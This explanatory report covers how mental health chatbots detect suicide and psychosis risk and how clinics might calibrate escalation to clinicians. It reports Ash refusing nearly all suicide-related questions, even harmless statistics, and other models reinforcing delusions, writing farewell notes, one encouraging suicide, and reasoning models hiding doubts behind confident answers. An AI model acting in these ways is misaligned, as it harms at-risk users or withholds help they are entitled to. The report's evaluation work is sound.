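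In both tests, chatbots were better at noticing a risk than at asking about it. VERA-MH's judge rated none of the 90 conversations as potentially harmful for failing to detect a risk, but rated half as potentially harmful because the chatbot never established whether the patient was suicidal or unsafe. In K-Bench, the average score for clinical judgement, which includes recognising a risk, was 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring the risk, by asking how immediate it was or what might protect the patient, was 79.9, with scores ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. The near-perfect detection scores may be too high, because a judge that misses a hint can't penalise a chatbot for missing it too.

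A good result also may not hold for a clinic's own version of a model. Telling models to act as a warm source of emotional support lowered K-Bench's combined score for judging and exploring risk in 37 of 61 comparisons, though it helped some of the weakest models a great deal. Having models do more computation before replying lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons. A clinic would therefore need to test the exact configuration it plans to use.

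### How realistic the simulated patients are

VERA-MH's clinicians found the simulated patients mostly realistic as people with mental health problems (a median of 4 out of 5) but less realistic in how they communicated (3 out of 5). Their ratings of how openly a patient disclosed risk matched the patient's profile only 36.5% of the time. Most mismatches were by one level, but they still matter because risk is hardest to detect in guarded patients, and the simulation doesn't reliably produce them. The test also has no patients under 18.

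Vowels and colleagues compared the wording of their simulated patients with that of 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot, and found substantial overlap. However, the real conversations came from studies that people at risk weren't eligible to continue, so the comparison covered only patients who weren't at risk. It therefore gives little reason to think that K-Bench's suicidal patients talk like real ones.

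Anyone can inspect VERA-MH's code and profiles, but a developer can also train a chatbot on them. K-Bench's cases and scoring instructions are secret, which makes cheating harder but also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Kivira Health, whose chief technology officer is one of K-Bench's two lead authors, paid for the engineering.

### Hints and intermediate levels of risk

The chief executive of mpathic, a vendor in this field, told Axios that most people at risk show it through subtle behaviour over time instead of saying so (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). The man with cancer is a fair example. Feeling like a burden is a known warning sign for suicide, so a classifier tuned for high recall might flag his sentence. A verifier tuned for precision might well discard it as a tired man's worry about his daughter's driving. That would often be right,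 since most people who say this aren't suicidal.

Better classification can't fully solve this, so the assistant has to ask him directly whether he ever wishes he were dead. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no evidence that asking about suicide makes people more suicidal, despite some people's worry that the question could plant the idea. So the chatbots in VERA-MH that never asked failed at part of detection, even if they noticed something was wrong.

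Intermediate levels of risk are also hard to judge. Stamatis and colleagues gave four models 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk in earlier work by McBain and colleagues. They put each question to each model 100 times and recorded how often it answered directly:

| Clinicians' rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
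| Low | 89% | 93% | 92% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A well-calibrated model would answer the harmless questions and decline the most dangerous ones. The three GPT models mostly did this at the two extremes, but GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. Ash was safe on the highest-risk questions largely because it rarely answered anything, including questions about national statistics. Its average answer rate was 11%, against 54% for GPT-5, but more than half of that gap comes from questions that clinicians rated as low or very low risk, so the gap overstates Ash's safety advantage. The medium-risk questions are hard to score because some come from people asking for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, who probably should get a direct answer.

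Clinicians also find the middle of the scale difficult. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians chose the same level of suicide risk (none, low, high or imminent) only 65.7% of the time, although they agreed far more often on whether a chatbot had responded well. Most of their disagreements about risk were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent, and the choice between those two may determine whether a nurse rings tonight or next week. A detector trained on one clinician's ratings would often look wrong to another clinician, even if it reproduced those ratings accurately.

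### Psychosis and mania

Someone in a psychotic or manic episode may not seem distressed. A man who believes that strangers are sending him coded messages might be excited and grateful for help decoding them. A woman in a manic episode might feel better than she has for years while she sleeps three hours a night and spends her savings. A detector built to find despair would find little sign of it in either case, and a chatbot that tries to be agreeable could make things worse by going along with what they say.

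Ash's audit didn't cover psychosis or mania, VERA-MH deals only with suicide risk, and K-Bench doesn't score psychosis or mania as risks. The broadest test covering both conditions comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 variants of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats, and that Chinese models did worse overall.

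Some models have improved more than others. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with a simulated user who showed symptoms of psychosis. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs, whereas Grok encouraged the user's suicide. The safer models grew more cautious as the chats went on, according to 404 Media.

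*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which based its test on real episodes in which chatbot users came to harm, reported less encouraging results. Newer or larger models weren't consistently better at avoiding behaviour linked to delusions, and harmful replies were much more common after longer conversations. These results are compatible with Transluce's findings, because some new models can be worse than old ones even if models improve on average, and the tests don't count the same behaviours. But a clinic shouldn't assume that upgrading to the latest model will solve the problem.

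### Distress inside an ordinary task

Transluce found that newer models still sometimes struggled when distressed users asked for creative writing or roleplay about suicide. Most were also too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*.

A request that mentions the user's own death may be innocent. If a man dying of cancer asks for help writing a letter for his daughter to open after his death, a good assistant should probably help, since many dying people want to leave one. The same request is alarming from a healthy 25-year-old man who lost his job that morning. A detector that looks only at the request can't distinguish the two cases, and blocking both would deny the dying man help. The assistant has to consider the request together with what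 the user wrote earlier and, if the reason for it is still unclear, ask why he wants the letter now.

Helpful and harmful behaviour also increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot may urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. This is better than writing the note without comment, as older models were more likely to do, but it makes replies harder to score. A test that only checks for a crisis number, as Ash's audit did, would pass such a reply. The crisis number suggests that the chatbot detected the danger, so this failure may lie less in detection than in what the chatbot does next.

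### What simulated and real conversations can show

Simulated tests and real-world audits can give very different failure rates for the same system. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash's conversational model gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time, and 10% after a follow-up designed to weaken its caution. The audit's rate for missing crisis resources was 0.015% of all conversations. The rates differ because the prompts deliberately asked for dangerous material, while most real conversations contain no risk. The simulated test also left out the classifier and banner and counted a different kind of failure, so neither rate can be used to predict the other.

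Testers usually reach a model through its API, the connection that developers use, so they often miss features that affect safety, such as the memory, moderation or crisis banner that the public app may add. *K-Bench* has this limitation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API with the chat interfaces people use, which it notes researchers almost never test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access to study the difference.

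Transluce also tried to make its simulated users more realistic without reading anyone's messages. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and passed on anonymised patterns, which Transluce used to revise how the simulated users talked. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on the companies to find the relevant chats. If their software misses people who only hint at suicide, the patterns will leave them out too.

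To find out what a detector misses, someone has to read many unflagged conversations, because misses are rare. If clinicians had read 500 of Ash's 19,200 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and found no missed risk, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 115 sessions. To lower that upper limit to about 19 sessions, they would have had to read 3,000 and again find no missed risk. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours, or roughly three months' work for one psychologist.

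A cheaper check is to take conversations in which clinicians have already confirmed a subtle risk, run them through the complete product, and count how many it catches. This would measure sensitivity to known kinds of hint, but not to kinds that nobody has noticed yet. A company that relies on its detector to protect suicidal users should be able to afford both checks, and should let outside clinicians read the conversations.

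## Whether a model can tell that a case is beyond it

An assistant can do harm by answering a question it should have left to someone else, even when the patient is in no danger. If nobody is watching the conversation, the software has to stop on its own, so its developers need a measure that separates the cases it can handle from those it can't. They usually use the model's confidence, which helps detect some reasons for stopping but is irrelevant to others.

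### Four reasons to stop

Suppose the man with cancer sends the clinic's assistant four questions in one week:

- He describes a new rash and asks what it is. The model gives a drug reaction a probability of 50% and shingles 45%. It is unsure of the answer, and its confidence shows this.
- He asks whether he can take more morphine tonight, but doesn't say how much he has already taken. Information is missing. The model's confidence may drop because of the gap, but not if the model simply assumes a typical dose.
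- He asks about his granddaughter's fever, and the clinic has tested the assistant only on adults. The model may be 95% confident and may even be right, but nobody has checked how often its 95% is right for children.
- He asks whether he should stop chemotherapy. Even if the model could predict with 99% confidence what most oncologists would advise, the decision would still belong to him, together with a doctor who can answer for the advice. Raising the figure to 99.9% would change nothing.

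The right response also differs from case to case. A clinician needs to look at the rash, whereas the assistant can start on the morphine question by asking what he has taken. If the assistant answers all four with "I can't help with that", it leaves the easy one unresolved and doesn't tell the clinic which of the others is urgent.

### An example of calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives a confidence of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Take 200 invented triage decisions, half with a confidence of 95% and half with 60%:

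| Model's confidence | Cases | Correct if well calibrated | Correct if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |

If the clinic lets the software decide the 95% cases and gives the rest to a nurse, it expects five errors among the 100 cases the software keeps. With the overconfident model it gets 20. (Where to draw the line depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

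A model can be well calibrated and still not identify which cases to hand over. If it reports 80% confidence in every case and is right in 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to pick out the fifth it gets wrong. A model may also be well calibrated across all patients because its overconfidence about those who play down their symptoms is offset by underconfidence about everyone else.

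### Measuring uncertainty

A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. On a multiple-choice question, developers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The probabilities are less informative in ordinary text, because they are split between different wordings of similar advice, such as "see a doctor today" and "ring the surgery this morning". Some companies also withhold the probabilities. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison for this reason.

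A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is, but its answer is only more generated text. On medical questions, the confidence it states tends to be too high and to predict errors less well than the token probabilities do.

Developers can also ask the model the same question ten times and check whether the answers mean the same thing. If six answers are "urgent" and four are "routine", a nurse should decide. This works with any model, but it multiplies the computing required and can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

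Conformal prediction turns probabilities into a set of answers with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 past cases whose correct triage level it knows:

1. It runs the model on them and records the probability that the model gave to the correct level in each case.
2. It finds the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities reach, say 0.30.
3. For each new patient, it keeps every level with a probability of at least 0.30.

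If the model gives one patient 0.85 for "emergency", 0.10 for "urgent" and 0.05 for "routine", only "emergency" stays in the set. If it gives another 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35, both "urgent" and "routine" stay, and a nurse has to choose. In symbols, P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(x) is the set for patient x, y is the correct answer and α is the permitted error rate, here 10%. (The exact method adjusts the cut-off slightly for the number of past cases.)

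The guarantee is attractive because it holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over patients like the 1,000 in the sample, so the sets could be wrong for every patient in a small group and still meet the 90% target. It also requires a list of possible answers and a record of which answers were correct in past cases.

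### When the answer isn't there

To test whether models recognise their limits, researchers remove something a correct answer depends on. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, built such a test, MetaMedQA, from multiple-choice medical questions. They tested twelve models and found significant gaps in the models' ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge and to notice when a question lacked the information needed to answer it.

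*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from many fields. A reply counted as an abstention even if it only expressed doubt or pointed out what was missing. Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one set, where the answers are unknown, but on almost none of those in MediQ, a medical set. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.

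The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. In a more recent study, Machcha and colleagues removed important details from questions. People who reviewed a sample of these judged that abstaining was right for 78% of them, but the model abstained on only 13% of that 78%. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time, which Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that it rarely abstains needlessly. But abstaining on questions at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages also fit a sample of just 49 questions with seven abstentions, so none of them is precise.

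A good clinician also knows when missing information doesn't matter. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 clinical scores. One, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Two or more points mean high risk. A man of 80 with high blood pressure already has two, so his risk is high whether or not he has diabetes. If he is 60 and has no other risk factors, his risk level depends on the missing diabetes result.

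Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models about 30 cases of each kind, using only scores that the model had explained correctly. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. The results for four of them with incomplete information were:

| Model | Answer possible: plain prompt | Answer possible: cautious prompt | Answer impossible: plain prompt | Answer impossible: cautious prompt |
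|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

The cautious prompt told the models to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if uncertain. In Watanabe and colleagues' results, six of the eight models did at least as well on the answerable cases with this prompt as with the plain one. That is more encouraging than their conclusion that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless abstentions. Even with the cautious prompt, though, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer to about four in ten unanswerable cases.

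In about four-fifths of the errors that the researchers analysed, the model had filled in missing information with a plausible value. Having each model review its own answer didn't help. For scores like these, though, a clinic can use a few lines of ordinary code instead of relying on the model to detect missing information. The code can calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and check whether they fall on the same side of the threshold.

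### Conversation with half the message missing

Patients don't offer "unable to determine" as an option. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, therefore took 50 health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and had four models reply. A safe reply would mention the gap, ask about it or avoid a definite conclusion. He also gave the models 100 multiple-choice questions from which he had removed either the correct answer or the description of the patient, and added an option that said so. The table gives the share of unsafe, overconfident responses:

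| Model | Correct answer removed | Patient description removed | Half of message deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 17% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 10% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 15% | 33% |

All four models answered at least 92% of the intact multiple-choice questions correctly, so they rarely lacked medical knowledge. Opus did worst on the altered questions but best in conversation, while Gemini did best when the correct answer was missing but worst in conversation. The samples are small, but a clinic can't assume that a model which abstains well in an exam will also abstain well with patients. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of MetaMedQA with two GPT models, suggests that confidence, recognising a missing answer and abstaining may be separate abilities.

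The rates for conversation are also rough because AI judges scored the replies. The last column leaves out each company's own judge. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its rate was 14% instead of 30%. Afrasyab also checked 33 of the shortened conversations and found that 14 still contained enough information for an answer, so a confident reply to those may have been fine.

### Asking the patient or calling a clinician

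An assistant that lacks information can ask for it before handing over the case. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three recent models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) make a diagnosis, request one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. They presented each of 50 synthetic cases with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the evidence, for a total of 200 situations.

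At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200. Even with all the evidence, they disagreed in 37 of 50. Gemini then made a diagnosis 92% of the time, whereas Qwen asked for more information half the time, although none was left. Qwen couldn't have known that, and in a real clinic a doctor can usually ask something else, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But switching from one model to the other would change how many patients reach a clinic's doctors, even if the clinic kept the same policy.

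Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions, by comparing the fact it chose with one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis after 68% of its own questions and 57% of the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate after its own questions (65%) than after random ones (67%). More information seems to have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis without improving its accuracy.

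Giving a model a way to call a human doesn't ensure that it will call for the right patients. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask or call a clinician, it avoided 14 of those errors but lost 43 of the correct diagnoses, and its overall error rate hardly changed. Yang and Wu couldn't directly measure whether it called for the right patients, because their cases specify the correct diagnosis but not when to hand over.

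### Doubts that don't reach the reply

A model's reasoning sometimes includes doubts that its reply leaves out. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that had been further trained for step-by-step reasoning with their versions before that training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented missing details and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

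In Watanabe and colleagues' test, by contrast, all eight models did better on unanswerable cases when told to reason step by step. So reasoning itself probably isn't the problem, but training that rewards correct final answers and gives no credit for "I can't tell" may be. A clinic that can see the model's written reasoning could use separate software to scan it for doubt, which might catch some cases where the reply doesn't show it.

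### Why emotional judgement is harder

All these methods compare the model with a known answer, such as the cause of a rash that a biopsy may reveal, and there is no such answer for how to respond to "I don't want to be a burden". Afrasyab asked two independent clinicians whether 50 replies had dealt appropriately with the missing information. One approved 26 and the other 35, and they gave the same verdict on 37 (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They were mostly judging ordinary medical advice, and agreement may well be lower on whether a reply was compassionate enough.

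Developers can still calibrate a model against a panel's majority vote. A confidence of 80% then means the panel would agree with the model in four out of five cases. This is useful, but a panel can misread a patient, just as the onlookers who label emotion databases can, and the model would then repeat the mistake confidently.

Measures of uncertainty can also fail here because consoling phrases are so common that a model can give them high probabilities whatever the patient meant. If asked ten times, it may produce ten versions of "I'm sure she's happy to help", and their agreement will look like certainty. Conformal prediction can't help if the list of possible meanings leaves out the right one. Checking with other models helps only partly. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four of Afrasyab's AI judges had approved.

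The conversation doesn't reveal the mistake either. A pharmacist may notice when software recommends the wrong dose, but if the software answers a frightened patient warmly and misses the point, he may say thank you and close the app. The record will then show a polite exchange with a satisfied user.

The clinic could learn more by having a nurse phone 200 patients, chosen at random from those whose conversations the assistant filed as needing no follow-up, and ask what had been on their minds. If 30 mention a serious worry that the assistant missed, its error rate in this sample is 15%, based on patients' own accounts. The clinic can then check whether the model's confidence was lower for those 30 than for the other 170. If it wasn't, the clinic shouldn't use confidence to decide which emotional conversations need a human.

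### A system that calls its own supervisor

Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a design for clinical AI in which the software assesses itself and starts the escalation. Roy argues that existing arrangements with a human in the loop depend too much on someone outside the software to trigger a review. The design has four layers:

1. The software estimates how uncertain its prediction is.
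2. It checks the prediction against the context and whether it can explain the result.
3. It monitors itself for ethical problems and for reliance on a poor proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal (satisfaction scores in place of good care, for instance).
4. It adjusts the oversight and enforces a human's final authority.

The layers sit within three zones, one for processing data, one for oversight and one for passing cases to humans. A feedback loop keeps the self-evaluation going.

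Uncertainty is only one of the framework's reasons for calling a human. But Roy sets out the architecture and its mathematics and leaves empirical validation for later, so there is no evidence yet that the framework catches cases a simpler system would miss. The tests of abstention give some reason to doubt the first two layers, because models often fill gaps without any drop in confidence. The third layer would need a reliable way to measure an ethical problem, which is at least as hard as measuring compassion. And if the same model supplies the judgement in every layer, one misreading of the man's remark could pass through all of them.

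### Fixed scope limits

A clinic can instead decide in advance which cases the software may handle. The researchers who tested AMIE, for example, excluded patients with mainly psychiatric complaints. Such a limit doesn't depend on the model's ability to detect cases it can't handle. If the clinic requires a clinician to answer every question about a child, the question about the granddaughter's fever goes to a clinician despite the model's 95% confidence.

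Some proposals apply the same principle to whole systems. *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026), a concept paper that has not been peer reviewed, would give a human the final decision in high-risk systems, active supervision in medium-risk ones and only monitoring in low-risk ones. *Risk stratified governance for clinical LLM use* reports on a similar scheme by Mohammad and colleagues, which would keep critical-risk uses out of routine care unless there is strong regulatory approval, evidence of safety, a consent process and a human who can override the system.

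Fixed limits send easy questions to busy clinicians and can't cover every hard one. They also work only if they are applied correctly. If a clinic requires a human to handle conversations about stopping treatment, but a language model decides which conversations those are, the clinic is relying on the model's judgement again. The man's remark about his daughter would probably not count as a conversation about stopping treatment.

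The most dependable limits therefore use facts from outside the conversation, such as the patient's age, diagnosis or type of appointment, or restrict what the software can do. An assistant without permission to cancel chemotherapy can't cancel it, however confident the model is. These limits suit groups of patients on whom the model hasn't been tested and decisions that belong to someone else. The model's confidence is more useful within the limits, for cases like the rash, where there is a right answer and the clinic has checked the model's calibration on similar patients.

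The clinic could require the nurse to make her two-minute call to every patient with advanced cancer who books an urgent appointment. She would then speak to the man that day, even if the software had filed his remark under "support at home" with complete confidence.

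## Setting the threshold for escalation

Suppose a clinic's model gives a 30% probability that the man with cancer wishes he were dead, but the clinic alerts a nurse only at 50% or more. That cut-off implies that missing a suicidal patient is no worse than making a needless phone call. Probably nobody at the clinic believes that, and someone just kept the software's default setting.

### The basic rule

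Call a patient a true case if he needs a human to take over, and let p be the probability that he is one. If the assistant escalates and he isn't a true case, the mistake has a cost, C_FP (for "false positive"), which includes the nurse's time and the patient's alarm. If the assistant carries on alone and he is one, the mistake costs C_FN (for "false negative"). The expected cost of escalating is (1 − p) × C_FP and that of carrying on is p × C_FN, so escalating is better when

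p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

or, rearranged,

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| A missed case is as bad as | Escalate above |
|---|---|
| 1 needless escalation | 50% |
| 10 needless escalations | 9% |
| 50 needless escalations | 2% |
| 200 needless escalations | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 2%, the clinic accepts about 50 needless calls for each necessary one. This ratio applies only to patients right at the threshold. The proportion of true cases will be higher among all the patients above it.

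*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts how Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975, to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The paper extends it to referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is close to escalation. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. With C_FN for B and C_FP for H, this is the same formula. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

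Putting numbers on the consequences of missed patients and needless calls is harder. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is still no consensus on how to determine such a threshold, despite several attempts. A clinic could start by asking its nurses how many needless calls they would make to find one more patient at risk. If they say 30, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3%.

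The formula also assumes that the clinician who takes over helps every true case. If the clinician helps only a share q of them, the threshold rises to C_FP / (C_FP + q × C_FN). With a cost ratio of 50 and q at one half, it is 3.8% instead of 2%. If nobody reads the inbox where alerts land, q is zero and, under the formula, the AI should never escalate. That is a good reason to make sure someone reads the alerts.

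### An example with 100,000 conversations

Take 100,000 invented conversations, of which 0.15%, or 150, are true cases, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It raises 135 true alarms and about 999 false ones. Now suppose that the assistant asks each flagged patient a clarifying question before it calls anyone, and that this keeps 95% of the true alarms and removes 90% of the false ones. A clinician spends 20 minutes on each case that reaches her:

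| | Detector alone | Detector, then a question |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 135 | 128 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 56% |
| True cases missed | 15 | 22 |
| Overall sensitivity | 90% | 85.5% |
| Clinician hours | 378 | 76 |

Adding the question saves about 300 hours but misses about seven patients who need escalation. The decision again depends on how many times worse a missed case is than a needless escalation. The question removes 133 false alarms for every true one it loses, so the clinic should add it if that ratio is below 133. The question is clearly worth adding if the ratio is 50, but if it is 200, the clinic should leave the question out and find the 300 hours.

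The overall sensitivity of 85.5% is 90% multiplied by 95%, which assumes that the detector and the question err independently, and they probably don't. If the patients the detector misses are also the ones who would give a misleading answer, the question misses fewer of the patients who are asked it, and overall sensitivity is higher than 85.5%. But if the same dark jokes cause false positives at both stages, the question removes fewer false alarms.

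The base rate matters even more. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, and most users have several conversations a week, so the share of conversations is probably lower. If that share were 0.015%, the detector alone would raise about 1,000 false alarms while finding 13 or 14 people, a positive predictive value of 1.3%.

### When a question can change the decision

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if the result is likely to influence what happens to the patient. The same applies to a clarifying question. With the invented error rates above, a worrying answer multiplies the odds of a true case by 9.5 (0.95/0.10), and a reassuring answer divides them by 18 (0.90/0.05). If the threshold is 2%, the answer can change the decision only when p starts between about 0.2% and 26%.

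The man with cancer, at 30%, is above that range. If he says he is fine, p falls to 2.3%, which is still over the threshold, so the nurse should ring him whatever he answers. The assistant should still ask, because the nurse can use his answer to decide how soon to ring.

This all depends on the assistant asking informative questions, which Qwen didn't reliably do in Yang and Wu's test. But those were diagnostic questions about synthetic patients. Asking a patient whether he ever wishes he were dead takes less ingenuity, and the more likely problem is that he won't answer truthfully.

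### A system that clarifies before it escalates

In July 2026 Sword Health, a digital health company, published a design that works this way across a whole conversation. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a safety layer that developers can add to any chatbot:

1. A small classifier reads each message together with everything before it, and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
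2. A larger model checks the flagged messages against a written policy. It gives more weight to signs of current or future danger than to alarming words, so it usually lets a metaphor or an academic question pass. An old suicide attempt neither proves a present risk nor rules one out.
3. If the larger model confirms a risk, the layer adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt. The chatbot should acknowledge what the person said, express concern, give crisis resources if the danger is imminent, and keep talking.

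Hopeless remarks, figures of speech and passive ideation call for a clarifying question before any decision to escalate. "I don't want to be a burden" would probably come under this rule. Areias and colleagues, however, use "escalation" to mean a change in the chatbot's own reply. The layer doesn't contact a clinician, so a clinic would have to add the handover.

To test the layer, they used 200 synthetic patients, built from real accounts of mental health problems, and had a language model play them in 662 conversations with GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. Five outside psychologists, who didn't know whether the layer was on, rated how the chatbot responded to risk. These are the estimated chances of each rating:

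| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with layer | Qwen alone | Qwen with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 63% | 89% | 28% | 88% |
| Too weak | 32% | 6% | 64% | 4% |
| Too strong | 4% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Missing | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The layer mostly replaced weak responses with appropriate ones. Excessive responses hardly increased, and ratings of rapport did not fall. The size of the gain is uncertain, particularly for GPT-5-chat, where the 95% interval runs from 7 to 50 percentage points.

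The layer detected 92% of the conversations in which at least one psychologist saw a risk, and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. It caught only 57% of individual risky messages. On average it raised its first flag about two turns later than the psychologists, although the typical conversation had no delay.

A false-alarm rate of 15% would be unworkable if every alarm went to a nurse. In the example of 100,000 conversations, it would produce nearly 15,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of alarms would be true. The rate should be lower in practice, because the test's safe conversations came from people describing mental health problems, and most real conversations contain nothing that looks like a crisis. A false alarm also does little harm if it only changes one reply.

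The study also tested the second check on messages that real people wrote. It removed 84% of the classifier's false alarms on one public set of prompts but only 21% on a set of Reddit posts about mental health, while keeping about 99% of the true alarms in both. With the Reddit figures, the invented clinic would still have 785 false alarms instead of 100. The checking model could only read these messages, whereas in a conversation the chatbot can also ask clarifying questions. Areias and colleagues didn't test a version without those questions, so it's unclear how much they add. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, and the tenth received an honorarium from it.

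### Learning to defer

The threshold formula represents clinicians' mistakes with a single average, q. But a nurse may be excellent at recognising despair and mediocre at recognising rashes. Learning to defer accounts for such differences. Developers train a model on past cases that record both the correct answer and the human's decision, so it learns which cases the human is more likely to get right.

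The idea grew out of work on models that may decline to answer, which Chow studied in 1970. If declining carries a fixed penalty c and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c, no matter who handles the remaining cases. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras and colleagues, replaced the fixed penalty with a particular decision-maker and let the model adapt to that person's strengths and weaknesses. For any given share of cases passed on, this was more accurate than simply rejecting the cases that were hard for the model.

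Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a training method and proved that it targets the right rule, which is to defer when the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model gives a drug reaction a 50% probability and dermatologists are right about 80% of similar rashes, the dermatologist should get the case. If consulting her has drawbacks, her advantage must outweigh them.

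Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, next to the diagnoses. For each training case, the quantity to minimise is

−log q(y) − 1[m = y] × log q(defer)

where q is the probability the model gives to each option, y is the correct answer and m is the human's answer. The term 1[m = y] equals 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. The model therefore always gains by favouring the correct diagnosis, and gains by favouring "defer" only in cases the human got right. A small model trained this way can concentrate on the patients whom clinicians tend to misjudge.

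Mozannar and Sontag also point out that the human may have information the model lacks. A nurse may see the man glance at his daughter, but the model has to predict from text alone that it would help for someone to see him. The method needs a correct answer for every training case, and nobody has one for what he meant by "burden".

### Clinical results

The best clinical evidence comes from medical images, where there is a right answer. *MPD²-Router* (2026) cites CoDoC, a 2023 screening system that chose between an AI model and the usual clinical workflow, and reports that it improved accuracy and reduced workload.

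However, researchers have often simulated the human. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with the AI's help 92.3%. Classic learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, in which the system passes the case to a radiologist together with the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a human.

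That is a large gain, but the "radiologist" was the pooled opinion of several radiologists who had read different images. The system did just as well when given only the name of the disease to look for, without the X-ray or the AI's output. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a one-page list of which diseases to leave to the software, which to leave to a radiologist alone, and which to leave to a radiologist with the software's advice.

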